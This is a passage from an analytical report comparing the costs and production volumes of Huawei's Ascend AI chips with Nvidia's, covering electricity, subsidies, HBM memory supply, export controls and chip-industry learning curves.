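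Electricity can cost more than a $426 chip itself. A 300-watt chip running continuously for three years uses about 7,900 kilowatt-hours, which cost $630 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An older chip that needed ten times as much energy for the same work would use $6,300 of electricity, so it would cost more overall even if the chip were free.

Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, argued that CSET's wafer prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm. Correcting them would make the older chips even more expensive relative to the newer ones, so this criticism does not weaken CSET's conclusion.

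CSET's conclusion doesn't apply to Huawei today. SMIC's 7 nm process would have counted as state of the art in 2020, and CSET warned about chips at least one generation older than 16 nm. CSET also used production costs, while AI companies now pay Nvidia tens of thousands of dollars per chip. At those prices, electricity is a much smaller part of the total cost.

### Comparing the Ascend 950DT with the B300

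The gaps in performance per dollar given earlier (3.4-fold at FP4 and none in memory bandwidth) are based on Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. By September 2026, however, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At $37,000, Nvidia's advantage per dollar grows to 6.2-fold in FP4 speed and 1.85-fold in memory bandwidth. A very large customer may well pay less than the quoted price.

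The cost formula also depends on power draw. The Atlas 350, a card with Huawei's 950PR chip, draws 600 watts and performs 1.56 petaFLOP/s at FP4, according to Tom's Hardware. At the same efficiency, a 950DT would need about 770 watts to reach 2 petaFLOP/s. A typical AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI, and the B300 probably draws somewhat more. Servers and cooling roughly double these figures. Colossus, for example, needed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about twice the chip's own draw.

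| Input | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price | $37,000 | $40,000 |
| Server and network, per chip | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Years in use | 4 | 4 |
| Power of the chip alone | 0.8 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Power with servers and cooling | 1.6 kW | 2.4 kW |
| Electricity price per kWh | 8 cents | 8 cents |
| Utilisation | 30% | 30% |

The $10,000 per chip for servers and networking is a guess at the low end of the plausible range. Colossus's hardware cost $35,000 per chip at a time when, by Epoch AI's estimate, the chips sold for $26,000 to $28,000, which leaves $7,000 to $9,000 for everything else. But Epoch AI elsewhere puts networking between servers alone at 19 percent of hardware costs, which would be almost $10,000 for a B300. A low figure favours Huawei, since its customers need more chips and therefore more servers and networking.

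With these inputs, a 950DT costs $11,750 a year in hardware and about $1,120 in electricity. It does 2 × 0.3 × 8,760 = 5,256 petaFLOP-hours of useful FP4 work, at $2.45 each. The B300 costs about $14,180 a year and does 35,478 petaFLOP-hours, at 40 cents each. Computing on the Huawei chip therefore costs 6.1 times as much.

The cost of using weaker chips depends heavily on the kind of work. The next table gives Huawei's cost as a multiple of the B300's, first for arithmetic and then for memory bandwidth. It includes the 950PR, which has slower memory and sells for more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000), according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

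| Chip and price | FP4 arithmetic | FP8 arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT at $20,000 | 4.1× | 2.7× | 1.2× |
| 950DT at $37,000 | 6.1× | 4.1× | 1.8× |
| 950PR at $12,000 | 3.2× | 2.1× | 2.3× |

The 950PR is the better buy for processing prompts, but its price is uncertain because Tom's Hardware relays a figure of 111,000 yuan for the Atlas 350. At its current price, the 950DT costs less than twice as much as Nvidia's chip for generating answers.

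Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most. Each row below starts from the 6.1-fold gap in FP4 costs.

| Change | Huawei's cost relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| 950DT sells for $20,000 | 4.1× |
| Utilisation of 34% for Huawei and 21% for Nvidia | 3.8× |
| Utilisation of 16% for Huawei and 21% for Nvidia | 8.0× |
| 950DT draws 600 or 1,000 watts | 6.0× or 6.3× |
| Huawei's customer pays 4 cents per kWh | 5.9× |
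| Huawei's customer pays nothing for electricity | 5.6× |

Utilisation has the largest effect. The percentages come from the training runs in the previous section, and the 16 percent is the lower estimate for Huawei's Pangu model. None of those runs measured FP4 work, so they give only a plausible range. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to reach higher utilisation because their software is better, which would put the true gap nearer the top of the range. Better software for Ascend chips could save a Chinese operator far more than free electricity would.

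Many Chinese companies cannot legally buy a B300, so the H200 is a more realistic alternative for them. It has the same FP8 speed as the H100. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 plus the 25 percent tariff, an H200 costs $32,500 and provides 2.3 times as much FP8 speed per dollar as a 950DT at $37,000. A company that can get a licence for H200s therefore has a strong financial reason to buy them.

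### Electricity for the same amount of computing

Huawei's larger systems use considerably more power for the same work. Nvidia's best Blackwell servers deliver 2.5 times the performance per watt of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by IFP, an American think tank that opposes such sales. A job that needs 100 megawatts of Blackwell servers would need 250 megawatts of CloudMatrix.

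At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the additional 150 megawatts cost $105 million a year. The Blackwell hardware for a 100-megawatt site costs about $520 million a year on the assumptions above, so CloudMatrix's extra electricity is a noticeable but bearable expense. If its owner paid 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, 40 percent of the American price, the two systems' electricity bills would be equal.

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, a three-year lag produces a 2.4-fold gap in efficiency, close to the gap between CloudMatrix and Blackwell, and a four-year lag produces one of 3.2-fold. The estimates for the 950DT and the B300 imply a 3-fold gap at FP8 and a 4.5-fold gap at FP4.

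Electricity could matter more in future comparisons if Nvidia's chips suddenly become much more efficient. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, as Epoch AI notes. If that holds, CloudMatrix would need 13.5 times as much electricity as Rubin for the same work, and at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its power bill would exceed the cost of the Blackwell hardware in the example. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Nvidia probably chose a favourable workload for its claim and Huawei's newer systems should be more efficient than CloudMatrix.

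### Cheap and plentiful power in China

Some commentators think cheap Chinese electricity already makes up for less efficient chips. Powell, in *The Tortoise and the Hare in AI*, estimates that the electricity to train a trillion-parameter model costs about $80,000 on an American cluster of H100s and $78,000 on a Chinese cluster of Chinese chips. Powell gives no source for these figures and assumes that the Chinese chips are only "slightly less efficient".

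Even if the figures are right, they are a weak argument. If electricity is 9 percent of the cost of training, the American run costs about $890,000 in total, and the Chinese saving of $2,000 is about 0.2 percent of that. With chips as inefficient as those in CloudMatrix, the Chinese operator would also have to pay about 60 percent less per kilowatt-hour than the American one to keep its electricity bill to $78,000.

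For FP4 work, no realistic difference in electricity prices could close the cost gap between the 950DT and the B300. Even if the 950DT's owner paid nothing for power, the B300's owner would have to pay about $3.18 per kilowatt-hour, 40 times the price in the example, for their costs to be equal.

When two chips are close in cost, cheap power can determine which is less expensive. If the 950DT still cost $20,000, it would be 1.2 times as expensive as the B300 per unit of memory bandwidth. Free electricity would lower that ratio to 1.06, and a small advantage in utilisation would close the remaining gap.

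China may benefit more from the supply of electricity than from the price. It will run short of chips long before it runs short of power for them. IFP notes that China has several times the generating capacity of the United States. The 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would together need only about 2.4 gigawatts, even if each drew as much power as a 950DT.

Pilz and colleagues projected in 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, and expected power to become the main constraint on further growth. To match it, a system with chips a third as efficient would need 27 gigawatts. If China could connect 27 gigawatts sooner than an American company could connect 9, it would have an advantage over a rival that could afford such a system but lacked the power to run it. China would also need enough chips to fill the site.

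### What subsidies can cover

Electricity subsidies, like low prices, can remove only a small part of the cost. The 160,000 950DTs for DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, for example, would cost $5.9 billion at the quoted price. With servers and cooling, they would need about 256 megawatts, so free electricity would save DeepSeek $180 million a year.

A subsidy for the chips would have to be much larger. Matching the site's memory bandwidth would take about 80,000 B300s, costing $3.2 billion, so DeepSeek would need $2.7 billion to cover the difference in chip prices. Matching the site's FP4 speed would take only 23,700 B300s, costing $950 million, so the subsidy would have to be almost $5 billion. TrendForce reports that DeepSeek wants the site mainly for answering users, so the $2.7 billion estimate, based on memory bandwidth, is probably the better guide.

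IFP argued that Chinese state subsidies could easily cover a 20 percent cost penalty for a weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia had hoped to sell in China. Covering an 85 percent penalty for one company is harder but still possible. However, subsidies may achieve less than their size suggests, because while a memory shortage limits the number of chips, helping one buyer pay more mostly raises the price for the others.

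### How much room Nvidia's margins leave

Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, so a rival could make worse chips at a higher cost and still sell them for less.

Epoch AI's cost model for Nvidia's B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, assumes $17,000 for a wafer, a yield of about 60 percent and $15 per gigabyte for HBM. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 mm², of which 39 would work, so the two dies in a B200 cost about $870. Its 192 gigabytes of memory cost $2,880. If one package in five fails, the dies and memory for each working B200 cost about $4,700. Packaging and other components add to this, but even if they doubled it, the total would be less than a quarter of the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300. Nvidia also has to pay for research and software, and it earns lower margins on complete systems than on chips.

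Google and Amazon avoid most of this markup by designing their own chips. Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 provides 1.9 times as much, according to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025. The comparison favors Google's and Amazon's chips because it counts what the two companies pay their manufacturers, which is close to production cost. But it gives an idea of how much more computing per dollar a Huawei chip could provide if it were sold at a lower margin.

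SMIC's low yields are probably only a modest obstacle to cheap chips. Suppose a SMIC wafer costs $20,000, more than twice CSET's estimate for TSMC's 7 nm process. If 35 percent of the dies work, the two dies in a 950DT cost about $800. If only 5 percent work, the lowest estimate IFP cites for Ascend chips, they cost $5,600. That is seven times as much, but still only about 15 percent of the chip's $37,000 price.

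Memory is the larger problem. At $15 per gigabyte, the 950DT's 144 gigabytes would cost about $2,200. TrendForce relays a Reuters report that Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market. At four times the $15 price, the 950DT's memory would cost about $8,600. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory.

To match the B300's cost per unit of memory bandwidth, Huawei would have to sell the 950DT for about $13,900. If Huawei lost one package in five, the dies and memory for each working chip would cost about $3,700 with memory at the normal price, which would leave plenty of room for profit. With memory at four times that price, they would cost $11,800, and packaging could use up the remaining $2,100 or so.

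Nvidia could also respond by lowering its prices. If it sold the B300 for $20,000, the 950DT would have to sell for less than $3,900 to match the B300's cost per unit of bandwidth, which would barely pay for Huawei's dies and memory. American export controls protect Huawei from such a price war in China, but not in other countries where Nvidia can sell its best chips.

### When even a free chip costs too much

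Huawei cannot make up for every gap by cutting its prices, because a free chip still needs a server, a network connection and electricity. On the assumptions above, these cost about $3,620 a year for a 950DT, while a B300 costs $14,180 a year with everything included. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the largest performance gap that a lower chip price could overcome:

14,180 / 3,620 ≈ 3.9

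The limit is 5.5 if servers and networking cost $5,000 per chip, and 2.7 if they cost $20,000. A price cut could therefore make the 950DT competitive on memory bandwidth, where the gap is 2. A price cut probably could not make it competitive on FP8 arithmetic, where the gap is 4.5, and almost certainly not on FP4, where the gap is 6.75. Higher utilisation would help Huawei by shrinking the effective gap.

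A Chinese laboratory that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips may decide to pay more to use weaker ones, but whether it can depends on the size of the project. At 6.1 times the cost, matching the FP4 capacity of a $1 billion American cluster would take about $6 billion, which a large company or a government could afford. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading supercomputer of 2030 would have $200 billion of hardware. Matching that at the same ratio would cost about $1.2 trillion.

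## Memory supply and the number of chips produced

Money helps only if there are chips to buy, and replacing strong chips with weaker ones takes many more of them. Matching the FP4 speed of 100,000 Nvidia B300s would take 675,000 Ascend 950DTs, about twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Even on McGuire's most generous assumptions, Huawei's chips from 2025 to 2027 would fill only about 600 SuperPoDs and fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems. Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its 72-chip racks in the same period.

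Huawei's output is low mainly because it cannot get enough HBM.

### From memory wafer to finished chip

HBM is made from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers. A memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer, etches vertical holes through them and fills the holes with copper. It then grinds the wafer down to tens of micrometres and stacks eight or twelve dies. One bad die or joint can ruin a stack. If each layer succeeds 95 percent of the time, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks work, but only 54 percent of twelve-layer ones.

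Each chip also needs logic dies. Huawei can finish only as many chips as its scarcest part allows, and which part is scarcest has changed over time. The first two rows below are based on SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), and the last two are based on Epoch AI.

| Period | Main limit on Huawei's output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Logic dies | SMIC was still struggling to expand, so Huawei relied on a stock of 2.9 million dies from TSMC |
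| Late 2025 | HBM | Huawei had more logic dies than memory to go with them |
| 2026 | HBM | The foreign stockpile runs out before Chinese production has grown much |
| 2028 | HBM, and increasingly the speed of each chip | Chinese HBM production grows, but Nvidia gets far more computing from each gigabyte |

In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, an older model, but expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips. For 2026, they estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs if it had HBM for all its dies, but no more than 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They point out that Beijing asked Washington to relax its HBM controls during trade talks, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

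China is not short of DRAM itself. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest DRAM maker, could process more than 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025 but lacked the equipment to turn many of them into HBM. Epoch AI expects CXMT to use less than 9 percent of its wafers for HBM in 2026.

### Whether SMIC has logic capacity to spare

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That looks like more than enough for all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026. They would need about 7,000 wafers a month at the yields calculated earlier for a factory where 70 percent of phone chips work. Even if only 5 percent of the Ascend 950's dies worked, they would need about 24,000, or 40 percent of the 2026 capacity.

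Other reports suggest that SMIC has less spare capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC wants to expand its 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started from 20,000. At 20,000 wafers a month and a yield of 5 percent, SMIC could not supply enough dies for Huawei's 2026 chips, even if it stopped making phone chips.

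SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three months at TSMC for similar processes. At that rate, wafers that SMIC starts after April don't become finished chips until the next year. Huawei is building its own factories, which could eventually produce more than SMIC does now.

SMIC therefore has ample capacity only if its yields are not terrible. HBM still seems more likely to limit chip production in 2026, since chip companies blame memory for their rising prices and Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory.

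### The 1.5 million chips of 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by calculating how many chips each source of memory can support. The H100-equivalents in each row of the table are calculated from Epoch's total by counting each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 H100s, which implies about 0.8 for each 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
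| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The stockpile estimate starts with 13 million foreign stacks of 16 gigabytes each, and assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used up about 122 million, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 replaced some that would have come from the stockpile, leaving enough for another 150,000. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

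Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. That is 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei would make, and each is on average about 6.6 times as powerful, so Nvidia's total output would be about 26 times Huawei's. Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the ends of Epoch AI's error ranges that most favor Huawei.

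The total of 1.5 million matches the number Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites, but it is harder to reconcile with Huawei's revenue forecast. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. At the $12,000 price given earlier, 750,000 950PRs would bring in $9 billion. That leaves $3 billion for the other 750,000 chips, or $4,000 each, far below the roughly $37,000 Huawei quotes for a 950DT. Huawei may give large discounts, keep many chips for its own cloud service, or deliver fewer than 1.5 million. The revenue forecast may also predate some of its price rises. Weak demand does not seem to be the explanation, since Tom's Hardware expects demand to exceed even 750,000 950PRs.

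### Output with Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also models Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM, to estimate what the company could sustain without foreign memory. The wafer figures come from SemiAnalysis.

| Input | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's wafers for HBM, per month at year-end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |

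XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, adds a tenth as much HBM as CXMT in this model, and Huawei gets all of it.

At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would make 360,000 a year, but it began 2026 at only 5,000 a month. Epoch AI also allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip, so the memory in 2026's chips comes from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. Together, these two adjustments cut the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output by a factor of four, to the 240,000 950DTs in the table above.

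Those chips are equivalent to about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026. By 2028, Huawei could make almost 1 million H100-equivalents a year, still only about 1 percent of the nearly 100 million Nvidia would be making.

Epoch AI splits this gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

output gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

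| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The 2026 figures can be checked from the chip counts. At 96 gigabytes each, 240,000 950DTs contain 23 million gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia has 73 times as much, or about 1.7 billion gigabytes, which is 285 for each of its 5.9 million chips. Nvidia therefore has about 2.6 times as many H100-equivalents per gigabyte as Huawei, close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.7.

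The memory shortage eases considerably by 2028, but the overall gap only halves. Epoch AI expects most of Nvidia's 2028 output to be Rubin Ultra, a chip with far more arithmetic capacity per gigabyte of memory. Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth. Its chips made with Chinese HBM would have the combined bandwidth of 300,000 H100s in 2026 (1.4 percent of Nvidia's total) and 2.8 million in 2028 (3.2 percent).

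These results depend on how much memory each company puts in a chip. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 gigabytes, both at the same bandwidth. If it sold only the larger version, the same memory supply would be enough for 160,000 chips instead of 240,000, and the 2026 gap would grow to about 300. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes for Rubin Ultra, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte. With a terabyte in each chip and no extra speed, Nvidia could make about a quarter as many, and the 2028 gap would fall to roughly 25. That gap stays above 20 at the extremes of Epoch AI's error ranges.

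The earlier release of the Ascend 960DT, which Huawei announced after Epoch AI built its model, does little to change this. The 960DT should be twice as fast as the 950DT, but it uses so much more memory (288 gigabytes) that Huawei would get a third less arithmetic from the same supply of HBM by making 960DTs instead of 950DTs. Huawei could design chips with less memory for the same amount of arithmetic, but it would then need more logic dies, which could make SMIC the bottleneck again.

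The 1 percent figure also leaves out the 950PR, which uses no HBM. Adding it to the 2026 total gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents with Chinese memory, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's output. This is probably a better estimate of what China can supply by itself in 2026, although the 950PR is much less useful for generating answers.

### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT has begun making HBM3E, the memory that brought in most HBM revenue worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported the small-scale production. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

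Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Raising CXMT's yield from 25 to 70 percent would give China 2.8 times as much HBM3E from the same number of wafers.

In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Epoch AI thinks HBM3 is good enough for the 950DT, so this may not matter much to Huawei at first. Later Ascend chips will need better memory, and Samsung is already selling HBM4.

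Reuters reports that CXMT's product will probably cost more than its foreign rivals' HBM3E. A company would normally struggle to sell worse memory at a higher price, but Chinese chipmakers have few alternatives.

### The 2030 estimate

China's HBM production could grow substantially by the end of the decade. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could reasonably process ten times as many HBM wafers in 2030 as at the end of 2026, by tripling its total capacity and using over 30 percent of it for HBM. Other Chinese memory makers would add to this.

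In a more optimistic scenario, Chinese companies together process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia's output would still be about seven times Huawei's, even if it had not grown since 2028.

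This rough calculation assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, and that the chip has 384 gigabytes of memory and performs 16 petaFLOP/s at FP4. Huawei had published no specifications for the 980 when Epoch AI made the estimate.

Smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, its output that year would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

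### Where the estimates differ

Published estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Computing output relative to Nvidia's in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (Chinese HBM only) | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | about 2% |
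| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | just under 4% |

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Patel and colleagues' figure for 2026 leaves out the 950PR and any leftover foreign HBM, so the comparable Epoch AI figure is 240,000 chips. The two figures are close partly by coincidence. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks and assumed that Huawei would put eight in each 910C. The 950DT needs only four, so Epoch AI gets a similar number of chips from about half as many stacks.

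McGuire says SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, put the number at 805,000 and dismissed the figure of 200,000. McGuire's median case for 2025 is therefore probably too low, but doubling it barely changes his conclusion because Nvidia's lead is so large.

All the estimates for 2026 and later are forecasts, and packaging could limit output before memory does. In that case, Epoch AI's figures for Chinese HBM would be upper limits.

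Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei's Chinese competitors would get 23 percent of China's HBM in 2026 and 32 percent in 2028. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei, China's total output from domestic HBM in 2028 would be about 1.5 percent of Nvidia's, compared with 1 percent for Huawei alone. One competitor, MetaX, told Ma's newspaper, the state-run Global Times, that its C600 chip had been in mass production since May 2026 using an entirely Chinese manufacturing process. A count based on HBM would also leave out chips like the 14 nm DF1000, which has ordinary DRAM on top of its logic.

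But a comparison of countries would have to include Nvidia's American competitors. Google, Amazon and AMD also buy large amounts of HBM, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to use less than half of the world's supply in 2028.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia could add more to China's computing power in the short term than CXMT could, but the US and Chinese governments both restrict its sales. The United States has allowed case-by-case licences for the H200 since January 2026, and has approved sales to ten Chinese companies. At first, the two governments' rules conflicted. According to Tom's Hardware, Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for their operations abroad.

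Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries of Nvidia H200s to China were still negligible in July. ByteDance and Tencent later received the first shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, but about 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

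Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

About 92,000 H200s would cost $2.4 billion at Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 each. A stockpile of 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth over $15 billion, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or through buyers elsewhere. If the stockpile is real, it has about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026, and more than all of those that will use Chinese memory.

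AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia cards that comply with the export rules. At list prices they would cost over $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips.

Renting chips abroad has become harder. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 counts for 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences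 to send such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for American companies.

### Whether imports take Huawei's customers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that giving up a market as large as China makes no strategic sense, and that American export policy had "already largely backfired". On this view, Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, and their money and software work help Huawei improve. Nvidia had 66 percent of China's AI chip market in 2024, according to the research firm Bernstein, and Huang said its share had since fallen to zero.

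McGuire argues that selling H200s would help China far more than it would hurt Huawei. He calculated that 3 million H200s sold in 2026 would provide more computing power than Chinese factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

As long as memory limits Huawei's output, McGuire has the better argument about volume. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without leaving an Ascend unsold. Imports could still reduce Huawei's income by forcing it to lower its prices, because the H200 is better value than the 950DT. CXMT would also find it harder to sell expensive, low-yield memory if its customers faced more competition. Huang's argument about software is stronger, because engineers who have Nvidia chips have less reason to fix the problems in CANN.

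The risk to Huawei's sales should grow as Chinese memory becomes more plentiful. The risk may come sooner for the 950PR, which does not need HBM and is similar to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 in speed and bandwidth. Huawei could lose some 950PR customers to three million cards from the RTX Pro 6000 family, although it cannot yet meet demand for the 950PR either.

Beijing seems to share Huang's view that imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers. In December 2025, McGuire thought China was refusing the weaker H20 mainly to win access to better chips. But Beijing still held back most H200s after Washington allowed them, so protecting domestic suppliers is a more likely motive. The Information reported, according to AsiaOne, that officials told companies in July they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running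 finished models. Huawei's chips are weakest at training models and best at running them, so this policy would let Chinese laboratories train on Nvidia's chips while reserving the other work for Huawei.

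## How Japan, South Korea and Taiwan caught up in chip making

Beijing's policy of reserving work for domestic suppliers makes sense if chipmakers get better by making and selling more chips. Economists have tried to measure this effect, mostly in memory chips. The lead in memory passed from the United States to Japan around 1980 and to South Korea in the 1990s. Taiwan later took the lead in logic chips, and China in flat-panel displays. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China's display makers could all buy advanced equipment from abroad, but SMIC can buy only some of it.

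### The learning curve

A learning curve relates the cost of making something to how much of it the producer has already made:

*c*(*Q*) = *c*₀ × *Q*^(−*b*)

*Q* is the producer's cumulative output, *c*₀ is the cost when *Q* is 1, and *b* determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If a doubling lowers the cost by 20 percent, then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. A chip that costs $100 in the first batch would cost $80 after two batches, $64 after four and $51 after eight. It takes a hundred batches to lower the cost to $23, because each doubling requires twice as much production as the last.

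Chip makers' costs fall with experience mainly because yields rise. Early in a memory chip's production, as many as 90 percent of the chips can be faulty, but this can later fall below 10 percent. A fall from 90 to 10 percent cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth, if the cost of a wafer stays the same.

For years, analysts assumed that chip costs fell by 28 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced this number to average chip prices from 1964 to 1975. To make a better estimate, they used the quarterly shipments of 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, from chips that stored about 4,000 bits (4K) to chips that stored about 16 million (16M).

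They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, a company with a larger share of the market can charge more above its cost:

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 means that a 1 percent fall in price raises total sales by 1.8 percent. A company with 18 percent of the market would therefore have costs equal to 90 percent of the price. These are costs after subtracting the value of the experience gained from making a chip.

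Irwin and Klenow tested whether chip makers learned from their rivals' production as well as their own. On average, costs fell by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But its rivals together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, so it learned more from their production than from its own.

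Chip companies learned about as much from each chip a foreign rival made as from each chip a domestic rival made. Japanese companies did not learn faster than others, though many Americans at the time believed they did.

Experience making one generation of memory chips helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable benefit in only two of the seven cases they tested. Newcomers could therefore enter when a new generation appeared. Seven companies entered the market with the 64K chip, while five left.

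The average learning rate is more reliable than the estimates for single generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall over time for reasons other than learning, the average hardly changed, but the rate for 1M chips dropped from 18 percent to 1 percent. A later study of DRAM, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found less learning after accounting for companies making several products at once, and found that companies learn the most early in a product's life.

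### Newer estimates for logic chips

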